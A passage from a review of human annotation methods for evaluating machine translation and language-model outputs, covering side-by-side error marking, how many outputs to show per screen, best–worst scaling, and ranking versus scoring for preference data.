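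Their advice on the number of ratings is the opposite of the rule of 15. With a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But they used experts and wanted to rank systems, so the result doesn't show how a developer who needs reliable labels for individual outputs should spend the money.

### Marking errors in two translations together

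Song and colleagues showed translators two translations side by side and still had them mark errors. They used news translations from WMT 2023, with 377 segments for Chinese–English and 104 longer ones for English–German. For each language pair, they formed five pairs of systems of similar quality. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing between the two without marking errors. For the choice, they used a five-point scale that ran from "much better" for one translation to "much better" for the other, with "about the same" in the middle.

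| | Errors, one translation | Errors, two side by side | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Time per translation | 100% | About 120% | About 40% |

The researchers reduced every annotator's answers to the same three results (one translation is better, the other is better, or they tie) before computing alpha, which makes the columns easier to compare than most such figures. The Chinese–English results exclude one annotator who marked far more errors than anyone else, leaving 220 segments.

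When annotators marked errors, showing them two translations instead of one raised alpha by 0.13 for English–German and 0.03 for Chinese–English. When they saw two translations, marking errors produced higher agreement than choosing between them, by 0.12 and 0.01 respectively. Agreement was hardly higher for choosing between two translations than for marking errors in one. The only large gain came from marking errors side by side in English–German. Song and colleagues present higher agreement as a main finding, but they say in their limitations section that the side-by-side methods did not significantly increase agreement among these experts.

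They suggest that choosing is harder than it looks, because annotators must weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once without writing anything down. Length also seems to matter. Song and colleagues split the segments into three groups by length. In the shortest English–German group, which averaged 11 words, alpha was 0.19 for errors in one translation and 0.31 for choices. In the longest, which averaged 129 words, it was 0.23 for errors and only 0.16 for choices. The advantage of choosing also disappeared in the longest Chinese–English group. These results are a reason to be cautious about comparing long chatbot answers in pairs, although each group contained only 34 to 74 segments.

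The display and the question seem to matter about equally, by one rough measure. Song and colleagues compared how often two of the three methods gave the same verdict on a pair of segments, counting ties. Verdicts matched in 63.5% of cases when only the display changed, 62.8% when only the question changed, and 55.4% when both changed. But the researchers didn't repeat any method with the same annotators, so some of the mismatches in each case are ordinary inconsistency.

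### Errors that both translations share

Side-by-side display had its largest effect on errors that appear in both translations. Suppose two systems both write "arabica beans", and an annotator marks "arabica" as a minor fluency error in one translation. For a fair comparison, the annotator should mark it in the other too. Song and colleagues looked for errors in wording that two translations shared, and counted how often the same annotator marked both with the same category and severity.

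| | Errors, one translation | Errors, two side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Paired systems, English–German | 40% | 78% |
| Paired systems, Chinese–English | 24% | 67% |
| Other systems, English–German | 42% | 61% |
| Other systems, Chinese–English | 24% | 45% |

When annotators saw one translation at a time, they treated most shared errors inconsistently, penalizing one system for something the other had also done. This probably explains why ties were so rare, since the side-by-side version used the same penalties and produced more ties. Showing systems' translations side by side raised consistency between them by an average of about 38 percentage points across the researchers' four definitions of a matching error. Annotators might still wrongly mark "arabica", which may be good English, as an error, but if they do so in both translations, the comparison is still fair.

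For systems that never appeared on the same screen, consistency rose by 19.5 points on average. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations makes annotators more aware of errors and sharpens their standards, and that these effects carry over to other screens.

Another possible explanation is the time gap between the annotations. The researchers took the single-translation annotations from a 2023 project with a different purpose and collected both kinds of side-by-side annotation in 2024. By then the translators had probably had more practice, and they had already judged these translations once. If those advantages account for all 19.5 points and helped the paired systems equally, the side-by-side display accounts for only about 18 or 19 of the 38 points. If the 19.5 points came from the habit of comparing, the display could account for all 38. The time gap also affects the comparison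 of alphas between annotating one translation at a time and two, but not the comparison between marking errors side by side and choosing, because both of those date from 2024.

If the habit of comparing carries over, experiments where the same people do both tasks will underestimate the effect of the display. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, for example, might have scored single responses differently if they had never compared pairs. A project could test this by having new annotators judge single translations, then pairs, then single translations again.

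### Rankings, missed errors and cost

All three methods put the paired systems in the same order, except for the English–German systems Online-A and Online-Y. Online-A did better by a statistically significant margin under both kinds of error marking, but when choosing between translations, annotators slightly preferred Online-Y, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). They had apparently called these two systems' translations equal in 37% of their choices, compared with 17% when they marked errors in one translation at a time.

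Song and colleagues found a significant difference in eight of the ten pairs of systems using choices, but in only six using each kind of error marking. These results don't clearly support their conclusion that choices are too coarse to detect subtle differences. Coarse answers may miss small differences in single sentences and still give a clear result when combined over many sentences.

One GPT-4-based system appeared in two English–German pairs. Its standardised error score was −0.29 beside another leading system and −0.31 beside a human translation. The other translation made almost no difference to its score, which suggests that a concrete task like marking errors limits contrast effects. But this is only one system, and its two partners were similarly good. Pairing it with a very poor translation would be a more demanding test.

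The display also changed which errors annotators found. In the Chinese–English data, total marked errors fell from about 13,300 to 9,800 when two translations were on the screen, but major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Some of these were errors that annotators had earlier put under style or terminology, and when the researchers checked 50 segments from one system, they also found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the single view. This fits the idea that two conflicting outputs draw attention to a factual mistake, which the translators could then check against the Chinese original. English–German showed no similar shift, and the gap between 2023 and 2024 could have contributed to the Chinese–English shift too.

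Marking errors in two translations side by side took about 20% longer per translation than marking each one alone, while choosing between the two took about 60% less. If marking one translation alone takes 100 seconds, marking a pair side by side takes 240 and choosing between them takes 80, so a project can collect three choices in the time it takes to mark one pair. The choices don't show where either translation went wrong, which developers need to know to correct particular faults or train software to find errors automatically.

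## How many outputs to show at once

Song and colleagues put at most two translations on a screen. WMT compares a dozen or more systems for each language pair, so its organisers could save time if annotators read the original once and judged several translations of it together. But each extra translation gives the annotator more to read and remember. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar and colleagues tested showing one to four translations together and recommended three. Their results support showing more than one translation but are only weak evidence that three is better than two.

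### The contrastive ESA experiment

Contrastive ESA adapts WMT's error span annotation. Each screen shows a whole document, split into segments of about a paragraph, with *k* translations side by side. Annotators mark minor errors, such as awkward phrasing, and major ones, such as wrong information, then score each translated segment from 0 to 100. They can return to earlier screens to change an answer.

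Annotators score translations instead of ranking them because ten translations of a document don't fit on one screen. If they ranked the few on each screen, a system's result would depend on which other systems it was shown with, as in the 2010 WMT rankings. With scores, the organisers can average each system's results across all screens. This works only if the other translations on a screen don't affect a translation's score.

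The researchers used 38 English documents from the 2025 WMT evaluation, with 97 segments of 10 to 120 words. The documents were news articles, screenshots of social media posts, and short narrated videos. Each had ten Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a professional translator. The researchers added two duplicates to measure repeatability. The 12 translations filled 12 screens at *k* = 1, six at *k* = 2, four at *k* = 3 and three at *k* = 4.

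Each annotator saw all 12 translations of a document, but only at one value of *k*, and a second set of annotators repeated all the work. The columns had the same width at every *k*, so a translation shown alone had no more room than one shown with three others.

Even at *k* = 1, the annotator saw 11 other versions of the document on other screens, so the experiment compares seeing translations together with seeing them one after another. Someone who saw only one translation of a document might judge it differently than in either setup.

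| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per translated segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Difference between two annotators' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Difference between one annotator's repeated scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Ranking stability (Kendall's tau) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |

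### What each extra translation costs

Showing three translations instead of one cut the time per segment by 31%, or 24.1 seconds. Adding the second translation saved 22.4 seconds, and adding the third saved only 1.7 more. With four, the time per segment rose.

Multiplying the time per segment by *k* gives the total time for all the translations of a segment on a screen, which was 78, 111, 161 and 237 seconds for one, two, three and four translations. The second translation therefore added 33 seconds and the third added 50. The fourth added 76, about as long as a translation took when shown alone.

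If annotators saved time only by reading the original once, each added translation would add the same amount of time. One possible reason that each adds more time than the last is that annotators have more pairs to compare. Two translations form one pair, three form three and four form six. Annotators may also lose their place more often on a crowded screen.

Part of the saving came from annotators marking fewer errors. At *k* = 2, they spent 29% less time on a segment but marked about a third fewer errors, so the time per error rose slightly, from 40.5 to 42.2 seconds. At *k* = 3, the time per error fell to 35.3 seconds, so annotators also worked somewhat faster.

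Zouhar and colleagues had expected annotators to mark more errors, because finding a mistake in one translation would help them find mistakes in another. The lower number may mean that annotators missed errors, or that they stopped marking harmless wording once they saw other translators use it too. Counting major and minor errors separately would help to tell which. In the Chinese–English data from Song and colleagues, annotators marked fewer errors overall with two translations on the screen, but more major accuracy errors.

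The saving also depended on the material.

| Seconds per translated segment | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 81.1 | 51.0 | 43.0 | 57.5 |
| Social media | 55.4 | 39.2 | 55.7 | 42.7 |
| Narrated video | 100.3 | 87.0 | 71.3 | 85.2 |

Zouhar and colleagues say the pattern was the same for all three types, but social media posts took as long at *k* = 3 as at *k* = 1. This may be chance, since there were so few documents of each type. Adding a second translation also saved surprisingly little time on videos, where sharing the source should help most. Annotators at *k* = 1 may not have rewatched the video for every translation.

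Other projects may not save any time. Annotators in the study by Song and colleagues took about 20% longer per translation when two were on the screen. They also had to assign each error to a category, so the two results are hard to compare.

### Whether three is better than two

Showing three translations at once gave the lowest disagreement between annotators and the most stable ranking. The drop from 20.0 points to 17.0 is larger than the statistical margin of about one point either way on each figure. But disagreement was 19.0 at both *k* = 2 and *k* = 4, so a real effect of *k* would have to appear at three and mostly disappear at four.

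The margins also don't cover the choice of annotators, which seems to matter more than *k*. The smaller trial used the same protocol at *k* = 1, but with different translators and only four systems. Disagreement was 13.4 points instead of 20.0, and a segment took 167 seconds instead of 78, which are bigger differences than any change in *k* made.

The differences in ranking stability are tiny. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.802 means that about 4.5 of them are in the wrong order when the organisers use only part of the data. At *k* = 3, the number is about 4.2.

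Annotators repeated their own scores most consistently when they saw four translations at once, but the figure may overstate their consistency. The researchers chose the translations for each screen at random. If they treated duplicates the same way, a translation and its copy would share a screen 9% of the time at *k* = 2, 18% at *k* = 3 and 27% at *k* = 4. An annotator who sees two identical columns will presumably give them the same score. But shared screens don't explain why annotators were least consistent at *k* = 2.

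When the researchers asked annotators how many translations they could manage at once, the answers were 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, so two of the six felt unable to handle three. Showing two translations gets nearly all of the time saving, and showing three may also slightly improve agreement. Since the evidence comes from one language pair and 38 documents, a project with other material should try both.

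### Better calibration or lost discrimination

Every system scored higher when annotators saw more than one translation, and the systems' scores moved closer together.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the ten systems | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Gap between best and worst system | 22.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Human translation's score | 75.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
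| Human translation's place | 5th | joint 4th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Difference between translations on one screen | n/a | 14.7 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Difference between translations on separate screens | 22.2 | 18.9 | 17.8 | 19.6 |

Higher scores are consistent with fewer marked errors. But the average score was highest at *k* = 2, so scores didn't simply rise with the number of translations. No annotator scored the same document at two values of *k*, so some of the variation may come from which annotators worked on which documents.

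At *k* = 3, two translations on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average, compared with 17.8 for two on separate screens. Zouhar and colleagues treat the smaller differences as a sign of consistency. Because the researchers filled the screens at random, translations on the same screen should differ in quality about as much as those on separate screens. The extra five points must come from the annotators. Their standards may drift from one screen to the next, which adds false differences between screens, or they may score translations on the same screen too similarly, which hides real differences.

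The systems' averages help separate these explanations. Between *k* = 1 and *k* = 3, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by about a sixth, and disagreement between annotators shrank by nearly the same proportion. Removing drift would make single scores less noisy but leave the gap about the same, because drift should mostly cancel out over 97 segments. The scores at *k* = 3 thus look much like the scores at *k* = 1 on a slightly narrower scale, with less noise but also less difference to detect. At *k* = 2 and *k* = 4, the gap shrank by more than a fifth and disagreement by only 5%.

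This is more consistent with lost discrimination than with better calibration, but it isn't conclusive, because higher averages leave less room at the top of the scale, which would also bring the systems' scores closer together. A direct test would add translations with deliberate errors of known severity and measure how many points annotators deduct for them at each *k*.

The human translation's rise could support showing several translations at once, since annotators who compare versions may notice merits they would otherwise miss. WMT's direct assessments had sometimes ranked good human translations below machine ones. But nobody checked independently whether this human translation was better than the machine translations ranked below it. It was also only one point behind the third-placed system at *k* = 1. When two annotators' scores for a segment differ by 20 points on average, the averages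 of two equally good systems will often differ by a point or two by chance.

### The effect of neighbouring translations

Zouhar and colleagues also checked whether a translation's score depended on its position on the screen and what was beside it. Position made very little difference.

Similar neighbours could lower a translation's score, because an annotator who has found an error in one translation knows what to look for in the next. To test this, the researchers compared a translation's scores on screens with more similar and less similar neighbours, measuring similarity by shared strings of letters. The average effect was only −0.2 points, but it may become more negative as *k* increases. It was +0.4 at *k* = 2 and between −0.5 and −1.1 at *k* = 4, depending on whether they measured similarity to the closest neighbour or averaged it over all neighbours.

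A translation scored about half a point lower when it was shown alongside stronger ones. This is a simple contrast effect, since annotators were scoring translations rather than choosing between them, though Zouhar and colleagues call it a decoy effect. It was largest when three translations were shown at once (*k* = 3), the number they recommend. There, a translation lost 1.4 points when the average score of the others was higher.

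The effect is reportedly smaller than the differences between systems, but this doesn't hold for every pair, since several neighbouring systems in the ranking were a point or less apart at *k* = 3. Random selection is the ranking's main protection, because it shows each system's outputs alongside a similar mix of others. For training a reward model on individual scores, half a point is negligible next to the 17 to 20 points by which annotators disagree.

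The effect is small compared with that in psychology experiments, where people judge coins or salaries on a scale without detailed descriptions. Marking errors first and then choosing a score with a detailed description probably reduces contrast.

### A clearer scale for one output at a time

In the smaller trial, which compared the older protocol with the new one at *k* = 1, annotators' agreement improved even though the number of translations shown at once stayed the same. The older slider had short labels at four points, such as "Flawed" at 33 and "Good" at 66. The new scale moves in steps of five and has five colour-coded bands, each with a description of how much meaning the translation conveys, how natural it is and how much editing it needs. A translation in the band from 65 to 80, for example, has minor inaccuracies and needs light proofreading. The new protocol also gave annotators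 clearer guidelines and a six-step tutorial.

Disagreement between annotators fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, nearly as much as it fell between one and three translations in the main experiment (from 20.0 to 17.0). Annotators also marked more errors, 3.5 per segment instead of 2.8, and took 11% longer. They rated the scales with the new descriptions 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for those with the old labels.

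Only agreement between different annotators improved. An annotator's repeated scores differed by 5.5 points instead of 5.9, a change well within the margin of error. Zouhar and colleagues also report higher ranking stability, but by their own figures it was slightly lower, at 0.962 for the new protocol and 0.964 for the old one. Because they changed the scale, guidelines and tutorial together, nobody knows which of these helped. Still, a project that has to show outputs one at a time can adopt all three changes.

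### WMT 2026

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes to its main translation task. A companion task, which tests software that scores translations automatically, uses the resulting contrastive ESA judgements as its gold standard (WMT, 2026). The main results appeared at the October conference in Budapest under the title *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale* (Machine Translate, *WMT26*, 2026).

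"Dynamic" refers to a second change. WMT previously used automatic scores to drop weak systems before people judged the rest. In 2026 it planned to have people judge almost every system but spend less time on the weak ones. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In one, annotators first judge a few items from every system. The software then repeatedly picks the next system to judge at random, favoring those currently ranked higher, so the second-placed system is half as likely to be picked as the first and the third-placed a third as likely.

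They simulated this on 37 earlier WMT campaigns. The method averaged 0.951 on a version of Kendall's tau that gives the top ranks the most weight, compared with 0.924 when every system got equal attention. However, they warn that annotators may become stricter as the translations they see get better.

Combining the two changes could weaken the protection that random selection gives. As weak systems become rarer, annotators judge them mostly early on, beside a mixture of good and bad translations, and judge the leading systems mostly later, beside other strong ones. A half-point contrast effect would then slightly favour the weak systems. It shouldn't change which system ranks first, because annotators judge all the leading systems beside similar ones, but the scores would understate how far ahead the leaders are.

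*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used the released data to check machine-built reference translations. The comparison with the human ranking covers 38 systems and 16 language pairs. Data on so many language pairs could help show whether neighbouring translations influence judgements similarly in all of them. But if all the judgements used contrastive ESA, the data can't show how annotators would have judged one translation at a time.

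### Comparing groups of robot behaviours

In robotics, annotators have compared far more outputs on one screen. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people compare groups of short videos of a simulated robot. Teaching a robot a simple behaviour such as walking can take more than 700 pairwise comparisons, so the researchers wanted to get more information from each answer.

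The software arranges all the robot's recorded movements in a circular chart, with similar ones together. The user picks two groups, such as clips of the robot falling over and clips of it staying upright, watches them side by side, and says which group is closer to the goal. The software can also suggest groups to compare.

One answer produces several training pairs. If one group has five clips and the other has eight, the software draws eight pairs, each with one clip from each group, so that every clip appears at least once. Using all 40 possible pairs often left the robot stuck with a mediocre behaviour in the researchers' tests.

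The paper's two main results come from different kinds of experiment. The first, a 69% improvement in the trained robots' performance, came from a simulation in which programs took the place of human annotators. The simulation included six tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, and the researchers measured performance by each task's standard reward. They compared three kinds of simulated annotator.

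| Simulated annotator | Average number of training pairs | Performance compared with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours chosen by the software | 400 | baseline |
| Compares two groups chosen by the software, up to eight behaviours in each | 1,209 | 41% higher, not statistically significant |
| Chooses the groups itself | 690 | 69% higher |

The simulated annotator that chose its own groups used the behaviours' true rewards to find a good spread from bad to excellent, which a real person has to judge by eye. The simulation also built in a lower error rate for group judgments, on the assumption that random errors partly cancel out when an annotator judges a whole group.

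When the researchers gave all three annotators the same number of training pairs, robots trained on comparisons of groups chosen by the software performed significantly worse than robots trained on comparisons of single behaviours. Letting the annotator choose the groups still helped, but the advantage over single pairs was no longer clear (*p* = 0.08). The gain in the simulation therefore came from having more pairs and choosing them well.

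The second result came from ten people who work with reinforcement learning. Each used both the standard pairwise tool and the group tool for 21 minutes to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. With the group tool they produced 86.7% more training pairs, and 10.8% of the pairs were wrong according to the task's true reward, compared with 12.8% for the standard tool. The robots also earned 61% more reward on average, but with only ten people this difference wasn't statistically significant.

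The 86.7% is based on the number of training pairs, not decisions, and one decision about two groups creates many pairs. It shows that people can supply training data faster this way, which matters if their time is expensive. It doesn't show that they judge faster. The group tool also gave them an overview of all the clips and let them choose what to compare, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more clips at once. Participants found the tool more efficient but harder to use, and one of the best performers called it "more cognitively demanding".

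### Short clips and long texts

The robot experts could handle whole groups of clips because their task was easy to judge by eye. The researchers had told them to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height only to break ties. A viewer can see this in a few seconds and can treat similar clips as one group without studying each one. The experts also gave one answer for the whole screen.

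An annotator can't compare translations or chatbot answers at a glance, because one wrong number can spoil a paragraph that otherwise looks the same as its neighbour. They have to read every text and remember it while reading the next. In contrastive ESA, they also have to mark errors in each text and score it. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would suit the much larger range of outputs from a language model, and recommend it for fewer than 200 behaviours per round.

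The amount of text on the screen may be a better guide than *k*. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes an English–Russian evaluation in which annotators saw eight translations at once, more than the three that Zouhar and colleagues recommend. But the English–Russian annotators judged one highlighted segment at a time, while the English–Japanese annotators saw whole documents averaging 2.6 segments. Three translations of such a document come to about eight translated segments, and four come to about ten, so the two screens were more alike than their values of *k* suggest. The English–Russian project didn't try other numbers, so it doesn't show that eight is a good choice.

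By this measure, an annotator could compare several one-line answers about boiling an egg, but two long research reports may be too much. A developer can find the limit for a particular kind of output with a small timed trial. The limit is reached when adding another output to the screen saves no time over showing it on its own, as happened with the fourth translation for Zouhar and colleagues.

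## Ranking, picking the best, or scoring every output in a list

A project that shows annotators several outputs at once also has to decide what to ask about them. The four answers about boiling an egg form six pairs. The imaginary annotator from that example, who slightly prefers A to B, orders between three and six of those pairs, depending on the question.

| Question | Answer | Pairs put in order | Possible answers |
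|---|---|---|---|
| Which is best? | A | 3 | 4 |
| Which is best, and which is worst? | A best, D worst | 5 | 12 |
| Rank all four without ties | A, B, C, D | 6 | 24 |
| Sort into tiers of similar quality | A and B, then C, then D | 5, and one tie | 75 |
| Score each from 1 to 5 | A 4, B 4, C 2, D 1 | 5, and one tie | 625 |

Picking the best of *k* outputs gives *k* − 1 pairwise comparisons, picking the best and worst gives 2*k* − 3, and ranking them all gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2. For nine outputs, that is 8, 15 and 36 comparisons.

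An annotator who compares two outputs at a time needs at least three comparisons to find the best of four, four to find the best and worst, and five to rank them all. With nine outputs, the minimums are 8, 12 and 19. Ranking all nine yields the most pairs for the effort, if the annotator can keep nine texts in mind. But one mistake in a ranking can make several pairs wrong. If D is the worst of four outputs and an annotator misreads it and ranks it first, three of the six pairs are wrong.

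### The middle of a ranking

The middle positions in a ranking are less reliable than the top and bottom. An output in the middle has close rivals on both sides, so it can be ranked too high or too low, while the best can only be ranked too low and the worst too high. The gaps in quality also tend to be smaller in the middle. If the quality of nine outputs follows a bell curve, the best is ahead of the second by 0.55 standard deviations on average, but the fifth is ahead of the sixth by only 0.27. With four outputs, the gaps are closer in size, at 0.73 between the top two and 0.59 between the middle two.

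People's answers should be less reliable when the gap in quality is smaller. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people stuck to their strong preferences more often than to their slight ones. This supports the link, but the test didn't measure reliability by rank. A project can measure that by having two people rank the same lists and counting how often they agree on first and second place, second and third, and so on.

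Output quality may also not follow a bell curve. If a strong model gives eight good answers and one broken one, everyone will agree on the worst, but the choice of the best will be close to arbitrary.

### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, which Louviere developed in 1991, annotators choose the best and worst of four items. This leaves only the order of the middle two undecided, as *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) illustrates. If the items' scores follow a bell curve, this is the pair annotators find hardest to order. Each item appears in several different sets of four, and its score is the percentage of times it was chosen as best minus the percentage of times it was chosen as worst.

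Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, tested the method on 3,207 English words and short phrases. In one condition, 20 online workers rated each term alone, from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). In the other, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. Each term appeared in eight sets, and ten workers judged each set.

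To measure reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the answers into two random halves, ranked the terms using each half, and correlated the two rankings. Best–worst scaling was more reliable, by a wide margin for some phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong".

| Terms | Best–worst | Rating scale | Rating scale, projected to equal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
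| 444 phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 83 positive phrases with a negation | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

The last column estimates how reliable the rating scale would be if workers had read each term as often as they did under best–worst scaling. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave both methods the same number of annotations, but they counted a screen of four terms as one annotation, the same as a single rating. Workers therefore read each term 80 times under best–worst scaling and 20 times under the rating scale. If rating errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates that four times as many ratings would raise reliability from *r* to 4*r* / (1 + 3*r*). On that rough estimate, best–worst scaling has no overall advantage, although it keeps a large one for the positive phrases with a negation.

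The same applies to the claim that best–worst scaling needs only 30% as many annotations to match the rating scale's 0.95. The half of the data that matched it contained three screens per term, or 12 readings, compared with ten ratings per term on the rating scale. The number of readings hardly matters for single words, which take almost no time to read, but reading is most of the work when annotators judge chatbot answers of several hundred words.

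The display also changed along with the question. Workers might have been just as reliable if they had scored all four terms on a shared screen, but the experiment didn't test this. The results do show that isolated ratings can be unsteady. When workers rated 180 of the terms a second time, minutes to days later, 37% of their ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points, and changes were more common after longer gaps.

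### Scores and rankings from the same screen

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, showed workers outputs together and let them score each one without a fixed scale. They took 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three online workers judge every output in three ways. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed number of points and the worker gives a sentence twice as good double that number. The third, RankME, also used magnitude estimation but had workers judge the systems' outputs relative to each other.

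The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is higher when more of the variation in scores comes from the outputs and less from the workers.

| | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, asked alone | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Quality, asked with the other two | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Naturalness, asked alone | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Naturalness, asked with the other two | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
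| Informativeness, asked alone | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Informativeness, asked with the other two | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

RankME had the highest agreement on all three qualities when workers judged one quality per task. Unlike ordinary magnitude estimation, it both showed workers the other outputs and asked them to rank them, so nobody can tell which change helped. Ordinary magnitude estimation also differed from the six-point scale in two ways, since it used a different scale and added a reference sentence.

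Asking about one criterion at a time made a bigger difference than either step. With RankME, agreement on overall quality was 0.68 when workers judged quality alone and 0.10 when they judged all three criteria together. RankME's advantage was also less consistent in the latter case, since ordinary magnitude estimation did better on quality and the six-point scale did better on informativeness.

Novikova and colleagues then discarded the scores and kept only which output had won, lost or tied in each comparison. They ranked the systems from these results with TrueSkill, a method that Xbox Live uses to rate players. The ranking matched the one from the scores for all three qualities. This is a modest test, with only three systems, but it changes only how the annotators' answers are used, while the display and the answers stay the same. The three systems came from a competition that also used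 RankME to evaluate 20 systems and a baseline, with five outputs per screen and ties allowed, according to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019).

A larger test of scores against order comes from Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*. Their method, EASL, has workers rank and score five items on one screen. The software keeps two numbers for each item, α and β, which both start at 1. A score *s* between 0 and 1 changes them to

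α + *s* and β + (1 − *s*)

and the current estimate of the item's value is (α − 1) / (α + β − 2). After scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, α is 3.1, β is 1.9 and the estimate is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7. This is simply the average of the scores. What α and β add is a measure of uncertainty, which shrinks with every score. The software uses it to choose the items it knows least about, then usually fills the screen with others of similar estimated value, since workers learn little from comparing an excellent item with a terrible one.

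The researchers compared EASL with scoring one item at a time and with a version that showed the same kind of five-item screen but used only the order of the items. In one experiment, workers judged how common 150 verbs are, and the researchers checked these judgments against a large collection of texts. In another, workers placed 150 political statements on a scale from very conservative (0) to very liberal (100), and the researchers checked the placements against earlier annotations.

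Both five-item methods approached the reference order faster than one-at-a-time scoring. Two rounds of EASL did about as well as scoring each verb alone three times, and four rounds did about as well as scoring each political statement alone six times. Every item on the screen was counted and paid for in this experiment, unlike in the best–worst experiment. But the five-item methods also selected which items to show, so the gain may come from that selection rather than from showing items together.

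The order of statements doesn't show how close each one is to the end of the scale. EASL and the version that used only order both put the statements in nearly the right order, but their scores differed. "The republicans are useless" and "Democrats are corrupt" had reference values of 100 and 0. EASL gave them 91.9 and 7.4, while the order-only version gave them 75.8 and 29.9. Sakaguchi and Van Durme point out that stretching the order-only scores afterwards wouldn't help if every statement in the set were liberal.

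Scoring outputs on a shared screen could also have lost information about how good each one was in absolute terms. In the 2006 translation evaluation, annotators used scores as rankings, so a 4 could mean the best of a bad set. There is no sign of this in EASL, whose values for the ten political statements in the paper are all within a point of those from isolated scoring. That is surprisingly close for averages of about ten judgements each, so the two sets of values may not be fully independent.

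When the display stayed the same, scores and rankings gave mostly the same order. In WMT's 2007 trial, agreement was also only somewhat better for ranking than for scoring. The best reason to collect scores is to learn how good the outputs are, and a project that needs only their order gains little from scoring them.

### Picking the best of four

Early work on training language models used the simpler method of having people pick the best output. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed people four outputs for each prompt, so that reading the prompt once gave more than one comparison. People picked the most positive continuation of a story in one task and the best summary of a Reddit post in another.

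An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped the ratings partly because good annotators often used the scale differently from each other. Many scores also clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Scores drifted during training because annotators adjusted to the model's changing outputs.

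Agreement on the best of four was low, even among the researchers.

| Who chose | Story continuations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a hired annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two hired annotators | 38% | 46% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% for agreement between researchers and hired annotators. With either set of figures, agreement differed by 15 points or more depending on who answered, even though everyone saw the same display and question.

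The 61% can't be compared directly with the 72.6% that Ouyang and colleagues reported for InstructGPT, because chance agreement is 25% for a choice of four and 50% for a choice of two. Corrected for chance, the 61% becomes a kappa of 0.48, close to the estimate of 0.45 for InstructGPT.

Kappa still doesn't make the questions equivalent, because the same annotators can look more reliable on either one, depending on how the outputs differ. Suppose two annotators see two equally excellent outputs and two equally poor ones, and choose at random between equals. They agree on the best output half the time, for a kappa of 0.33. If they judge all six pairs instead, they agree on the four pairs that mix excellent and poor, and on half of the other two, for 83% agreement and a kappa of 0.67. Now suppose one output is excellent and three are equally poor. The annotators always agree on the best output,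 for a kappa of 1, but they agree on only 75% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.5.

A choice alone also doesn't show why the annotator made it. The hired annotators preferred the trained model's summaries, which mostly copied sentences from the post, to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick way to check accuracy, and they suggest asking annotators what is wrong with a summary or how to correct it. Annotators who disagree about which fault matters most may still agree that the faults the others name are real.

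### Scoring first, then ranking

The InstructGPT project collected scores and rankings in the same session. An annotator first saw each output individually, gave it an overall rating from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. After rating every output, the annotator saw them together and ranked them from best to worst. Annotators ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for the reward model's training data.

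This order is close to Hsee and Zhang's advice to consider each option by itself before comparing, although by the fifth output the annotator had already read four others for the same prompt. Annotators may then rank the outputs to match the scores they have just given.

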